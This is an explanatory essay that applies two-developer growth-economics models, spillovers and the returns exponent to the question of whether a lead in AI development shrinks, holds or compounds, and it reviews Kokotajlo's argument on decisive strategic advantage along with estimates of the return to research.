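# When a lead in AI development shrinks, holds or compounds: two-developer models with partial spillovers

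## Two developers and one equation of progress

Two-developer models of AI progress are small sets of equations about two organisations that compete to build better AI while some of what each discovers leaks to the other. The equations come from growth economics, where they help explain how research makes countries richer. Applied to AI, they bear on a disagreement about whether an early lead grows because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, or shrinks because rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff and copy its methods.

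*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, makes a detailed case for the feedback. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, improving the systems also improves the researchers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that firms with fairly small differences in technical skill could therefore end up with large differences in what their AI can do. But they only list this as a possible consequence, and their model has a single developer with no rival, so it doesn't show such a gap emerging.

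The case that leads erode begins with historical evidence. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper models which anyone can download have matched the capabilities of expensive private ones after a short delay, often under a year. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares how far 12 developers trailed the best rival before a release with how much they improved at that release. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. This is consistent with catching up, but the pattern came mostly from developers improving in their weak categories, which they can do without learning anything from a rival.

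Both mechanisms can act on the same pair of developers at once, so the dispute is about which is stronger and under what conditions.

### Efficiency, and why it leaks

Suppose a developer needs 900 units of computing power to train a model. A year later, with a better training method and cleaner data, it needs only 300 units to train an equally good one. Its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. If the developer still uses 900 units, it gets a model that would have needed 2,700 a year earlier.

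Tripling in a year is a realistic but uncertain figure. Cunningham and colleagues use it in their calibration, based on an estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

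Finding better methods also takes computing power, since researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90 percent. *Research compute*, written C, is the computing power a developer spends on finding better algorithms rather than on serving customers, which competes for the same chips.

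Discoveries are what economists call nonrivalrous, meaning that one person's use of a discovery leaves no less of it for anyone else. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) gives the example of a computer chip design, which ten factories can use as easily as one once someone has invented it. It also quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1813 that a man who lights his taper at another's gets light without darkening the other's. A rival that learns a training method can therefore make full use of it without taking it from the discoverer. Hiring away the scientist who knows the method does take something from the discoverer, because a scientist can work for only one of them at a time. Whether the rival learns the method at all depends on secrecy, publication and staff turnover, not on nonrivalry.

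### One developer

The equation goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Growth models of the time tied the growth rate of knowledge to the number of researchers, so that a growing research workforce meant ever faster growth. Jones argued that the history of industrialised economies did not fit, and loosened the link between existing knowledge and new ideas. With AI quantities in place of the originals, the equation reads:

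discoveries per year = θ · C^λ · K^p

K is *usable knowledge*, the algorithmic efficiency a developer can apply. Discoveries are measured in the same units, so a developer with K = 100 that makes 50 units of discoveries ends with K = 150.

θ (theta) covers everything else that makes research productive, such as the skill of the staff and the difficulty of the field. Jones's main input is researchers. Here it is compute, and the people sit inside θ. That swap is a real simplification. Cunningham and colleagues keep human labour separate, and they report that an attempt to measure how well compute can stand in for researchers was inconclusive.

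λ (lambda) is the *compute exponent*, the percentage rise in the discovery rate from one percent more research compute. At λ = 1, twice the compute brings twice the discoveries. Below 1 it brings less than twice, and Jones gives duplication as the reason: two teams working side by side sometimes find the same thing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets the matching exponent at 1/2, so that four times the research compute only doubles the pace. Gan assumes that value and does not estimate it.

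p is the *returns exponent*, the percentage rise in the discovery rate from one percent more usable knowledge. Two of the forces inside it pull against each other. Past discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. They also use up the easy finds, as in a pond of 100 fish where each catch makes the next one harder. AI adds a loop of its own, since more efficient algorithms yield more capable models, and those models help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this loop simply adds to the rest. To take invented numbers, let the first two forces net out at 0.2. Let one percent more efficiency raise capability by 2 percent, and one percent more capability raise the discovery rate by 0.3 percent. The loop is then worth 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and p is 0.8.

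The value 1 matters because of what happens to percentage growth. Dividing the equation by K gives:

growth rate of K = θ · C^λ · K^(p−1)

Suppose a developer with K = 100 discovers 50 units a year, a growth rate of 50 percent. We then look at the same developer when K has reached 200 and its compute is unchanged.

- At p = 0.5 it discovers 71 units a year, and its growth rate has dropped to 35 percent.
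- At p = 1 it discovers 100 units a year and still grows by 50 percent.
- At p = 2 it discovers 200 units a year, and its growth rate has doubled to 100 percent.

When p is between 0 and 1, discoveries still come faster as knowledge grows, but not fast enough to keep knowledge growing at the same percentage rate. Discoveries slow down only if p is negative.

Forethought illustrates the same two outcomes with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs AI researchers that write one paper a month each, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. If successive doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 8 months, though physical limits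 would end the series earlier. In Jones's equation each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so the slowing case corresponds to p of about 0.42 and the runaway case to about 1.42. Published estimates of the feedback fall on both sides of the threshold, and a later section assesses them.

### Adding the rival

Jones warns against applying a one-country model to one country, because Taiwan and China both benefit from ideas that people create all over the world. The same goes for an AI developer. Give each of two developers its own equation, with D for its own discoveries per year:

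D₁ = θ · C₁^λ · K₁^p

D₂ = θ · C₂^λ · K₂^p

Then let a share of each one's discoveries reach the other:

growth of K₁ = D₁ + s · D₂

growth of K₂ = D₂ + s · D₁

The new letter, s, is the *spillover share*, the fraction of one developer's discoveries that the other can use. At s = 0 neither can use the other's discoveries, and at s = 1 each can use all of them, so both gain the same amount each year regardless of who made the discoveries. The share applies only to new discoveries, not to the knowledge the leader already had. Spillovers can also take other forms. Gan has the follower close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, and in Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), one actor's gains raise another's research productivity.

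A leaked discovery raises the follower's K at once and, through K^p, also raises the number of discoveries the follower makes from then on.

Suppose the leader starts the year with 200 and the follower with 100. They have equal research compute, p is 1, s is 0.2, and θ · C^λ is 0.5, so during the year each developer makes new discoveries equal to half of what it already knows.

| | Leader | Follower |
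|---|---|---|
| Usable knowledge at the start | 200 | 100 |
| Own discoveries | 100 | 50 |
| Received from the rival | 10 | 20 |
| Usable knowledge at the end | 310 | 170 |

The leader starts the year with twice the follower's knowledge and ends it with 1.82 times as much. Spillovers account for the whole change in this ratio, since without them the two would end at 300 and 150, still a factor of two. They add 5 percent to the leader's starting knowledge and 20 percent to the follower's. The difference between the two still grows, from 100 to 140.

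The single-step calculation holds each developer's discovery rate at its January level. If new knowledge feeds into research continuously, the developers end the year at about 348 and 199, and the ratio moves in the same direction, to 1.75.

If the returns exponent is instead p = 2, and θ is rescaled so that the follower still discovers 50, the leader discovers 200 and ends the single-step year at 410. The follower receives 40, twice as much as before, and ends at 190. The ratio rises from 2 to 2.16, with the same leak and the same compute. (p = 2 is an extreme assumption. If new knowledge fed into research continuously, the leader's knowledge would become infinite before the year ended.) Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about their mechanism, and whether the lead shrinks or grows depends on p and s.

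### What the equations take for granted

Both developers have the same θ, λ, p and s, and a leaked discovery reaches the other developer immediately. In practice, there is a *diffusion lag*, written τ (tau), between one developer's discovery and the other's use of it.

The equations also assume that the two developers never make the same discovery. If both find the same trick in the same month, s · D₂ adds to developer 1's progress for something it already knew. This assumption fits poorly with a λ below 1, which allows for duplicated work among teams inside one developer. The more often the two developers make the same discoveries, the more the equations overstate the value of a leak.

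The compute levels C₁ and C₂ are also given from outside the equation, although better models bring in revenue that buys chips. Later sections add the lag, change the form of the spillover and let compute depend on capability.

Treating knowledge as one number is a harder problem to fix. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some discoveries are worth more to a developer that trains bigger models. Epoch AI cites the paper's comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Switching to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. Two developers with the same knowledge could therefore differ in efficiency if one trains bigger models.

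### When progress arrives from outside

Many forecasts make the simpler assumption that algorithmic efficiency depends only on time and rises at the same rate for every developer. Economists call such progress exogenous because it comes from outside the model. Jones's equation treats progress as endogenous, meaning that the developers' own research produces it.

Fogelson and colleagues supply a clean exogenous case. They compare a frontier developer, which multiplies its spending on training compute every year, with a "meek" one on a fixed budget. Better algorithms and better hardware multiply what both get for their money, by the same yearly factors g_a and g_h. The frontier developer's spending grows by a further factor g_i. If both begin with C₀, then after t years their effective compute, meaning training compute times efficiency, is:

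frontier: (g_i · g_a · g_h)^t · C₀

meek: (g_a · g_h)^t · C₀

Dividing the first by the second leaves only g_i^t, so the gap depends only on the ratio of compute budgets. If the frontier developer doubles its spending every year, it is ahead by a factor of 8 after three years, whether algorithms improve threefold a year or tenfold. Such a model can't be used to study whether a lead in algorithms shrinks, holds or compounds, because it doesn't allow either developer to have one.

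Assuming a common level of efficiency is acceptable for Fogelson and colleagues, who want to know whether a widening gap in compute still shows up in measured performance. On any score with a ceiling, it eventually stops showing up. But the assumption is hard to defend as a description of competing developers. Epoch AI's piece calls it "clearly false", since some labs have better algorithms and data than others, though its author had made the same assumption in an earlier paper. One critic has calculated that, without the assumption, true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the earlier paper estimated.

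Whether progress depends on time itself is also in doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023. Both changes yield larger efficiency gains as training runs grow, so much of what looked like steady progress over time may have come from using more compute. The result depends on extrapolating small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. It also concerns the compute used to train a model, whereas C in Jones's equation is the compute used for research. It therefore weakens the case that progress is exogenous without confirming that it is endogenous.

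## Three ways to measure a lead

In the earlier example with a spillover share of 0.2, a year of continuous research brought the follower closer by the ratio but left it further behind by the difference, which grew from 100 units to 149. Both descriptions are correct, because "the gap" can mean any of three quantities:

- The *difference in knowledge* is K₁ − K₂.
- The *ratio gap* is K₁ / K₂, the leader's usable knowledge divided by the follower's.
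- The *clock-time lead* is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now.

### One head start in three units

Suppose two developers have equal and constant research compute, nothing leaks between them, p is 1, and each triples its efficiency every year. The leader started six months earlier. Six months of growth multiplies efficiency by the square root of 3, about 1.73, so when the follower's efficiency is 100, the leader's is 173.

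| Year | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio gap | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 173 | 100 | 73 | 1.73 | 6 months |
| 1 | 520 | 300 | 220 | 1.73 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1,559 | 900 | 659 | 1.73 | 6 months |
| 3 | 4,677 | 2,700 | 1,977 | 1.73 | 6 months |

Without leaks, the difference triples every year while the other two measures stay constant. With leaks, those two change as well. If the example with s = 0.2 runs for two more years, the difference keeps growing, the ratio gap falls to 1.45, and the clock-time lead shrinks from about 12 months to about 8.

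Economists who compare countries or social groups face the same choice of measure. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, proposed reporting distances in time alongside the usual differences and ratios. In one of Sicherl's examples, men's average wage in 1976 was 37 percent above women's, and men had reached the women's 1976 level seven years earlier. When growth is steady, a simple formula links the ratio to the time:

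clock-time lead = ln(ratio gap) / growth rate

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rate is continuous, so a yearly tripling is a rate of ln 3, or 1.10. Since ln 1.73 is 0.55, the lead is 0.55 / 1.10, or half a year. If both developers improved tenfold a year instead, the same ratio would be a lead of less than three months. Faster growth shortens the clock-time lead even when the ratio hasn't changed. Converting between a ratio and a clock-time lead is therefore unreliable for AI, because the pace of algorithmic progress is so uncertain. Across Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 times a year for that pace, a ratio of 1.73 could be a lead of anywhere from nine and a half months to less than two.

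A lead in time can also be measured backward or forward. The backward measure, defined above, is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level. The forward measure is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Sicherl gives the example of a wage gap that is 12 years measured backward and 10 measured forward, because the lower wage is rising faster than the higher one did. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of AI models that anyone can download, uses the backward measure because a gap can be timed only once an open model has matched the closed model. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several benchmark scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 matched them in January 2025, which counts as a gap of 4.3 months.

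### Kokotajlo's argument for lasting leads

Confusing two of these measures invalidated an argument that one AI project could pull away from the rest. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed a "soft takeoff", in which the arrival of advanced AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would still gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to take over the world, whether or not it did so. Many people expected that progress would instead spread across many projects and none would dominate.

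The argument had four steps:

- Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. A 30-year lead would therefore have been enough.
- If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be worth as much.
- Technology projects often have leads of about that size.
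- A leading AI project could keep its lead for several years, because leaks, spying and the pressure to sell products would not speed up 10 to 100 times as well. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

A toy model supported the last step. In it, each project publishes or hoards each innovation it makes, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard is ahead, and if it also adds to its hoard slightly faster than the runner-up, the gap widens. It doesn't have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, since it can use everyone else's public work too. Kokotajlo expected the gap to widen even faster if each innovation also sped up further innovation.

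Kokotajlo promised an improved version within two weeks but never published it, later explaining in a note on the post that working on it had revealed a big mistake. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* places the mistake in the last step. The toy model shows a growing lead in hoarded ideas, but the argument depended on a lasting lead in years. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to be the same number of years ahead. Commenters had also attacked this step, but Kokotajlo says none of them spotted the error.

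The review rebuilds the toy model so that a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use (p = 1). If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in clock time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they still reach the motorway three seconds apart.

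Next, suppose only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from its own research and 90 percent come from public discoveries. This is like a strong wind supplying most of the acceleration and pushing both cars equally. In an invented example, two projects each gain 100 ideas a year and the leader is 100 ideas ahead, so its lead is one year. Progress then speeds up tenfold. During the next year, both projects receive 900 public ideas, while the leader finds 100 of its own and the follower finds 80. The leader is now 120 ideas ahead, which is a lead of about six weeks at 1,000 ideas a year.

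A clock-time lead shrinks when an acceleration in innovation reaches both projects on the same date, as the wind does. According to the review, such leads shrink automatically as innovation speeds up, but in the version where everyone hoards, innovation speeds up and the lead doesn't shrink. The follower gets the same acceleration later, when it reaches the same stock of ideas.

### Does power follow ideas or months?

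One commenter on the review asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. If so, a shrinking clock-time lead might not matter. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called the model "a bit janky", because it tied power to clock-time leads and then added the assumption that the necessary lead shrinks as progress accelerates. Kokotajlo thought it would probably be better to tie power directly to ideas, ideally with data showing that the necessary number of years has fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

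The original argument already comes close to that model. If the world produces 100 ideas a year and domination takes a 30-year lead, the leader must be 3,000 ideas ahead. At ten times the pace, the necessary lead is 3 years, which is again 3,000 ideas. The commenter's suggestion therefore fits Kokotajlo's own premises, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. A project that is 3 years ahead before the acceleration leads by only 300 ideas and must increase that lead tenfold. It can do so if its own research drives the acceleration. If most new ideas are public, the increase has to come from the small part of progress that the project keeps to itself. Similarly, according to the review, holding a 3-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

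Kokotajlo still considered this possible. The review suggests that a company that carried out 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. Another commenter argued that hoarding gets easier if technology accelerates and spying doesn't. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shortening of the lead.

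### Why the clock-time lead stays fixed without spillovers

The result for the two cars doesn't depend on p = 1. With equal, constant compute and no spillovers, each developer follows

growth of K = θ · C^λ · K^p

Only K changes on the right-hand side, so two developers with the same K progress at the same speed, even if one reaches that K years after the other. Suppose the follower reaches K = 100 today and the leader reached it six months ago. Over the next month, the follower makes the same gains that the leader made in the month after it passed 100, so it ends the month where the leader was six months earlier. The same holds for every later month. In symbols, if the lead is L at the start, then K₂(t) = K₁(t − L) at every later time t.

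The travel time between two levels confirms it. To get from level a to level b, a developer needs

(b^(1−p) − a^(1−p)) / ((1 − p) · θ · C^λ) years

or ln(b/a) / (θ · C^λ) years when p is exactly 1. The formulas contain no calendar date, and every other quantity in them is the same for both developers.

The ratio gap and the difference do depend on p. In the table below, the follower starts with 100 units of knowledge and the leader is six months ahead. The follower initially discovers 100 units a year at p = 0 and 50 at p = 2. At p = 1, both developers triple their knowledge every year, as before.

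| Returns exponent | Ratio gap now | Ratio gap in a year | Difference now | Difference in a year | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 50 | 50 | 6 months |
| p = 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 73 | 220 | 6 months |
| p = 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 33 | 200 | 6 months |

At p = 2 the leader's knowledge becomes infinite after 18 months, when the follower, still only six months behind, has 400 units. Physical limits would stop this growth long before then, but the example shows that a constant lead in months is a poor measure of relative strength.

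*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, contains a milder case. In its August 2027, China's AI project is two months behind the leading American one. AI speeds up the Chinese project's research by a factor of 10 and the American project's by a factor of 25, up from 10 in June. The two-month gap therefore represents between 20 and 50 months of progress at the ordinary human pace.

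The proof also answers a question from a reader of Kokotajlo's review, who asked what happens if ideas get harder to find. Harder ideas lower p and slow both developers equally at each level of knowledge, so the clock-time lead doesn't change. Spillovers and unequal compute do change it. So does equal compute that grows over time, because the follower then passes each level with more chips than the leader had there.

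### From knowledge to performance

Users of AI notice how well it performs rather than the developer's knowledge, meaning its algorithmic efficiency. The performance gap between two developers can shrink while the gap in efficiency or compute behind it grows.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, showed this for validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Theirs is the original version of the frontier-and-meek comparison that Fogelson and colleagues use. Both developers start with a budget of $1,000, and the frontier developer's spending grows 3.57-fold a year, while algorithms improve 2.8-fold and hardware 1.4-fold. Loss falls with effective compute C according to

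loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Both developers approach the floor of 1.7, and the frontier developer gets close to it sooner. The gap in loss therefore widens at first, peaks after about 3.3 years, and then narrows. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 in place of 0.155, the peak comes after nine or ten years. Running their equations forward from equal budgets gives these figures:

| Year | Frontier's compute advantage | Gap in loss | Frontier's clock-time lead |
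|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 6 | 2,100 times | 0.17 | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

After ten years the gap in loss is less than half its peak, but the meek developer is further behind in time than ever. Fogelson and colleagues find nearly the same lag with slightly different growth rates. In their version the meek model progresses at 0.55 times the frontier's speed, so after ten years it is where the frontier was after five and a half.

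Fogelson and colleagues then ask which performance measures behave as loss does. Let P(C) be a model's performance at effective compute C, and suppose that P never falls as C rises. Two developers' effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. If P has a ceiling, the gap in performance always shrinks to zero eventually, because both developers approach the same ceiling. If P has no ceiling, the gap shrinks to zero only when P grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof for measures without a ceiling also assumes that P's rate of growth relative to log log C eventually moves in only one direction.)

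The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, and two lines with different slopes keep moving apart. If we take the logarithm again, the gap between them approaches a constant, so a measure must flatten even faster than log log C for the gap to vanish. This condition is demanding because a millionfold increase in compute, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations, raises log log C only from 3.83 to 4.09.

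Benchmark scores from 0 to 100 have a ceiling, so the gap between two models' scores shrinks in the long run, as does the gap in validation loss. But the gap grows when measured by task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The same underlying skill can produce both results. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one error ruins it. If the error rate per step is ε, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. In a made-up example, the frontier model's error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent while the meek model's falls from 2 percent to 0.3 percent. The gap in error rates shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.2, while the frontier model's advantage in task length grows from 35 steps to 462.

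Games have a similar pair of measures, strength and win rate. A player's Bradley-Terry strength is a rating that works like a number of lottery tickets. A player with 900 tickets beats one with 100 in 90 percent of games, and 9,900 tickets would raise that to 99 percent. Strength can rise without limit, but the win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100 percent. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the best chess engines no longer offer an advantage to anyone who only wants to beat humans.

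All these results assume that algorithmic progress is shared. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier company may keep some of its methods secret, which would slow the meek developer down. They argue that their long-run conclusions hold as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely. That is right for measures with a ceiling, but the long-run outcome may take a very long time to arrive.

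When two developers have equal training compute, the whole lead comes from secret methods, and the dividing line between measures that show a shrinking gap and those that show a growing one moves to log C. If the ratio gap stays at 1.73, the ratio of their effective compute also stays at 1.73. A measure that rises with log C then shows a constant gap, since log(1.73 · C) − log C is log 1.73 at any C. The gap shrinks on measures that flatten faster than log C and grows on measures that rise as a power of C, as the task horizon seems to. A follower can therefore close in on the leader's benchmark scores without learning anything from the leader or narrowing the gap in efficiency.

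### Which measure for which question

The ratio gap is the most informative measure of whether a research lead compounds or fades. Without spillovers, the clock-time lead stays constant at every value of p and the difference grows whenever p is above zero, so neither can distinguish the two cases. The ratio gap shrinks when p is below 1 and grows when p is above 1. A ratio gap of 1.73 also means that the follower needs 1.73 times as much training compute as the leader to build an equally good model.

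The clock-time lead is useful for questions about warning and preparation. If one developer's model can help a novice build a weapon, defenders need the forward-looking version, which is the number of months before a second developer's model can do the same. The clock-time lead is a poor guide to how long the leader could safely stop work, because a leader that stops also stops producing discoveries that can leak to the second developer.

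In a contest between the two developers, the importance of a lead depends on how an advantage in knowledge turns into results. If a government contract goes to whichever model scores highest, even a tiny lead is enough to win it. If the prize is military dominance, the outcome depends on how large an advantage is decisive, and Kokotajlo's figure of 30 years is estimated from history rather than measured.

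## The returns exponent: whether a head start feeds on itself

With equal, constant research compute and no spillovers, a follower that starts six months behind stays six months behind. The ratio gap is therefore the factor by which the leader's knowledge grew over the last six months. It widens if the leader's percentage growth rate rises and narrows if that rate falls. A head start therefore compounds only if accumulated knowledge raises the percentage growth rate, which in Jones's equation depends on the returns exponent p.

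### Three curves

If we choose units in which θ · C^λ equals 1 and measure time in years, the equation becomes

growth of K = K^p

and its solutions for three values of p are:

- p = 0.5: K = (t/2)², where t is the time since the developer started from nothing
- p = 1: K = e^t
- p = 2: K = 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the curve becomes infinite

The follower's curve is the same with t − 0.5 in place of t.

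| Returns exponent | Moment | Leader | Follower | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | year 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| p = 0.5 | year 5 | 6.25 | 5.06 | 1.23 |
| p = 0.5 | year 10 | 25.0 | 22.6 | 1.11 |
| p = 1 | year 2 | 7.39 | 4.48 | 1.65 |
| p = 1 | year 10 | 22,026 | 13,360 | 1.65 |
| p = 2 | 1 year before T | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| p = 2 | 0.5 years before T | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| p = 2 | 0.1 years before T | 10.0 | 1.67 | 6.00 |

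Other values of p follow the same pattern. Each developer's knowledge grows at the rate θ · C^λ · K^(p−1), so the logarithm of the ratio gap changes at the rate

θ · C^λ · (K₁^(p−1) − K₂^(p−1))

Because K₁ is larger than K₂, this is positive when p is above 1, zero when p is exactly 1 and negative when p is below 1. (Once discoveries leak, p above 1 is no longer enough, and the lead compounds only if the spillover share is also below a critical value.)

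The further p is from 1, the faster the percentage lead changes. Each doubling of knowledge multiplies a small lead by about 2^(p−1). At p = 0.5, a 10 percent lead shrinks to 0.3 percent after ten doublings.

### What the infinite value means

When p is above 1, the doublings of knowledge get shorter and shorter, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The time left until the curve becomes infinite is

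1 / ((p − 1) × current growth rate)

If knowledge is now tripling every year, that is eleven months at p = 2 and about eleven years at p = 1.08.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before that date. Forethought expects the returns to research to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. But it sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species intelligent enough to do science. Training time could slow progress much earlier. If a new model takes two months to train, a discovery can't improve the AI researchers within a week. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model larger.

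The follower can still catch up after the leader's curve becomes infinite, because its own curve becomes infinite six months later. Suppose p is 2 and both developers face the same ceiling at K = 100. When the leader reaches the ceiling, compounding has given it 51 times the follower's knowledge. Six months later the follower reaches the ceiling too, and the ratio gap falls to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities become infinite in finite time, from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate rises without an increase in outside inputs such as staff and chips. The two coincide if p stays above 1 forever. If it doesn't, growth can accelerate for a while and then slow, and a lead can widen during the acceleration without an explosion.

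### Research by people and research by AI

Most evidence about p comes from a time when people did the research. Let E be research effort, measured in researchers. Then

discoveries per year = θ · E^λ · K^φ

Here φ (phi) is the percentage rise in the discovery rate from one percent more knowledge *when research effort stays the same*. Unlike p, it leaves out AI's help with research.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so effort is proportional to C · K. Substituting this for E gives

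discoveries per year = θ · (C · K)^λ · K^φ = θ · C^λ · K^(φ+λ)

The returns exponent is therefore p = φ + λ.

Empirical papers usually report a third quantity, the *return to research*, r. Forethought defines it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. It is easier to measure than φ or λ because it needs only two growth rates. If knowledge grows at a steady rate while effort also grows steadily, the growth rate θ · E^λ · K^(φ−1) must be constant. The growth of E^λ must then exactly offset the decline of K^(φ−1), which gives

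r = growth rate of K / growth rate of E = λ / (1 − φ)

When φ is below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than 1 − φ, which is the same as φ + λ being greater than 1. So if AI does all the research and its effort rises one for one with K, then p exceeds 1 exactly when r does. But the two numbers differ:

p = 1 + λ · (1 − 1/r)

If r is 1.2 and λ is 0.5, then φ is 0.58 and p is about 1.08. Under these assumptions, p stays below 2 however large r is, because φ is below 1 and λ is at most 1. The case p = 2 illustrates the mechanism, but it would require AI to add more to research than extra copies of itself, for instance by also becoming smarter.

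Progress can be fast even when the return, r, is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. But the ratio gap for a leader one month ahead falls from about 2 to about 1.2 over that period.

### Estimates of the return to research

Forethought collected estimates of r for several kinds of software. For image recognition, with research effort measured by the number of researchers in the field, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming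 jobs and computer science degrees to get r = 4, but advises readers to take this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

Forethought's overall best guess is between 1 and 4, because the estimates omit some improvements made after pretraining and most gains in what AI can do. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past software improved while computing power was also growing, and some of the improvement may have depended on that growth. Both adjustments are matters of judgement.

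These figures describe whole fields, in which developers also learned from each other. This doesn't have to bias r, because with equal developers and a constant spillover share, spillovers multiply everyone's discovery rate by 1 + s and leave the ratio of the growth rates unchanged.

A more serious objection is that the standard equation lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that are all necessary. Better efficiency lets AI do more work per chip on tasks it can already do, and better capability lets it do new ones. Research accelerates only if both improve fast enough,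 because if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow the rest, and if only capability improves, the same chips must cover more and more tasks.

To calculate the return to efficiency, Tadepalli estimates how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling, giving most weight to the compute used to run models, and divides that by the growth of staff at AI companies. This gives r = 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability estimate relies on task horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. These horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates roughly 60 percent of the work that only humans can still do. The return to capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

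The lower of the two returns, usually the one for efficiency, determines the outcome. Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are noisy and based on past data. The main uncertainty is the pace of efficiency gains. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations that use the slowest fifth of values for that pace, and in 85 percent of those that use the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out possible shortages of compute for experiments and training, which could prevent acceleration too.

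The table converts the main estimates into values of p, assuming that AI does all the research and that λ is 0.5, the value Gan assumes.

| Basis of the estimate | Return to research r | Returns exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, cited by Tadepalli | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.05) |
| Image recognition, cited by Forethought | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.14 (0.88 to 1.29) |
| Language models, cited by Tadepalli | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 1.24 (1.03 to 1.34) |
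| Forethought's guess with fixed hardware | 0.5 to 2 | 0.50 to 1.25 |
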